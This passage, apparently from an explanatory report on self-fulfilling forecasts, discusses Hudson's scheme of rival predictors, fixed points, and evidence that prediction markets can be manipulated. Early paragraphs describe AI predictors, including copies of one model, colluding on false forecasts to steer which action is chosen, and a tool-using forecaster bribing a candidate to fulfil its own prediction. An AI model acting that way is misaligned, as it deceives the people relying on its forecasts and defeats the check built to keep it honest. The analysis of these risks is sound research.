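Two copies of one model would have the same information, but the theorem also assumes that each predictor treats its rival's forecast as fixed. If a copy instead reasons that its twin will report whatever it reports, it expects a score of zero for every possible forecast, true or false, so manipulation doesn't change its expected score. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that models treat a rival's forecast as fixed.

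Predictors whose only goal is to maximize their scores have little reason to collude, since any gain for one is a loss for the others. Predictors with some other goal are more dangerous. If two predictors both had the goal of getting action 2 chosen, they could agree to report 20% for action 1 without lowering either one's score. Each could gain 0.223 by breaking the agreement, but copies of one model, or predictors that meet repeatedly, might keep it. A reader of Hudson's post similarly warned that such a scheme works only if the predictors cannot learn to cooperate, and that it does not change any preferences they have about the world.

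Another reader asked about predictors that can do more than predict. If everyone expects Bob to win an election, one predictor could forecast a win for Alice and bribe Bob to drop out. Hudson agrees that competition would reward this, but replies that predictive models can only predict by default. This reply is less reassuring for a forecaster built on a general model that can also use tools.

### One public forecast

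Competition can help even when there is no list of actions and only one forecast is published. In Hudson's version, rivals see the published forecast before making their own, which stay hidden until the outcome is known. In the earlier example, a lone predictor announces 80% for an event that then happens 68% of the time. A rival would report 68% and score better by 0.029 on average. The predictor whose forecast is published can avoid losing only by announcing the fixed point, 60%.

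In the bank example, the predictor can avoid a loss by announcing 10%, 60% or 90%. Competition removes its preference for whichever fixed point is most predictable, but doesn't make it prefer the calm week. Hudson calls this a second-best solution that could still be disastrous.

The newspaper must also decide in advance whose forecast it will publish. If it picked one at random after receiving both, a predictor facing a rival who said 10% could gain about 0.02 on average by saying 85%. If the newspaper published the 85%, a run would follow 86% of the time, and the rival's 10% would then score poorly.

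### Prediction markets

Ordinary prediction markets also have many competing forecasters. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market that pays each trader for accuracy. The price is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital, and the event's probability depends on that price. A trader with little capital can hardly move the price, so they gain little by exaggerating their forecast. The table applies this model to the example with a fixed point of 60%.

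| Traders with equal capital | Price | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 60.3% |

If traders were instead paid for beating one another, as in Hudson's scheme, two would be enough to bring the price to 60%.

A single large trader can keep the price wrong. If one trader held half the capital and many small traders held the rest, the price would be 62.3% and the event would happen 60.9% of the time. Each small trader would correctly forecast 60.9%, so their forecasts would be more accurate than the price. Where several fixed points exist, as in the bank example, even a market of only small traders could settle near any of them.

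Real markets are often thinner than the model assumes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. The person being forecast controls the outcome and can trade. These markets typically had nine other traders, and the event happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final price implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. The overpricing appeared even where the person never traded, so manipulation by that person cannot fully explain it. The study does not test whether a high price made people try harder.

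Prices can also stay wrong after a trade that carries no information. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports an experiment in which random trades on Manifold shifted prices for weeks, especially in markets with few traders. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from markets that strictly limited how much each person could bet. It simulates a rich, biased trader among others who partly follow the price, to find when such a trader can hold the price away from the truth.

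A distorted price matters more if people act on it. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that a price changes behaviour mainly when it moves and stays there, and that donors, journalists and party officials respond more than voters. On the betting platform Polymarket, Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2024 election rose by about 11 points after the June debate, but only 2 points of that rise remained four hours later. It rose by the same amount after the July assassination attempt and stayed up. Nechepurenko expects the second rise to have had much more influence, but does not measure whether either one led anyone to give money or change sides. We therefore still don't know how strongly a real election responds to a change in price.
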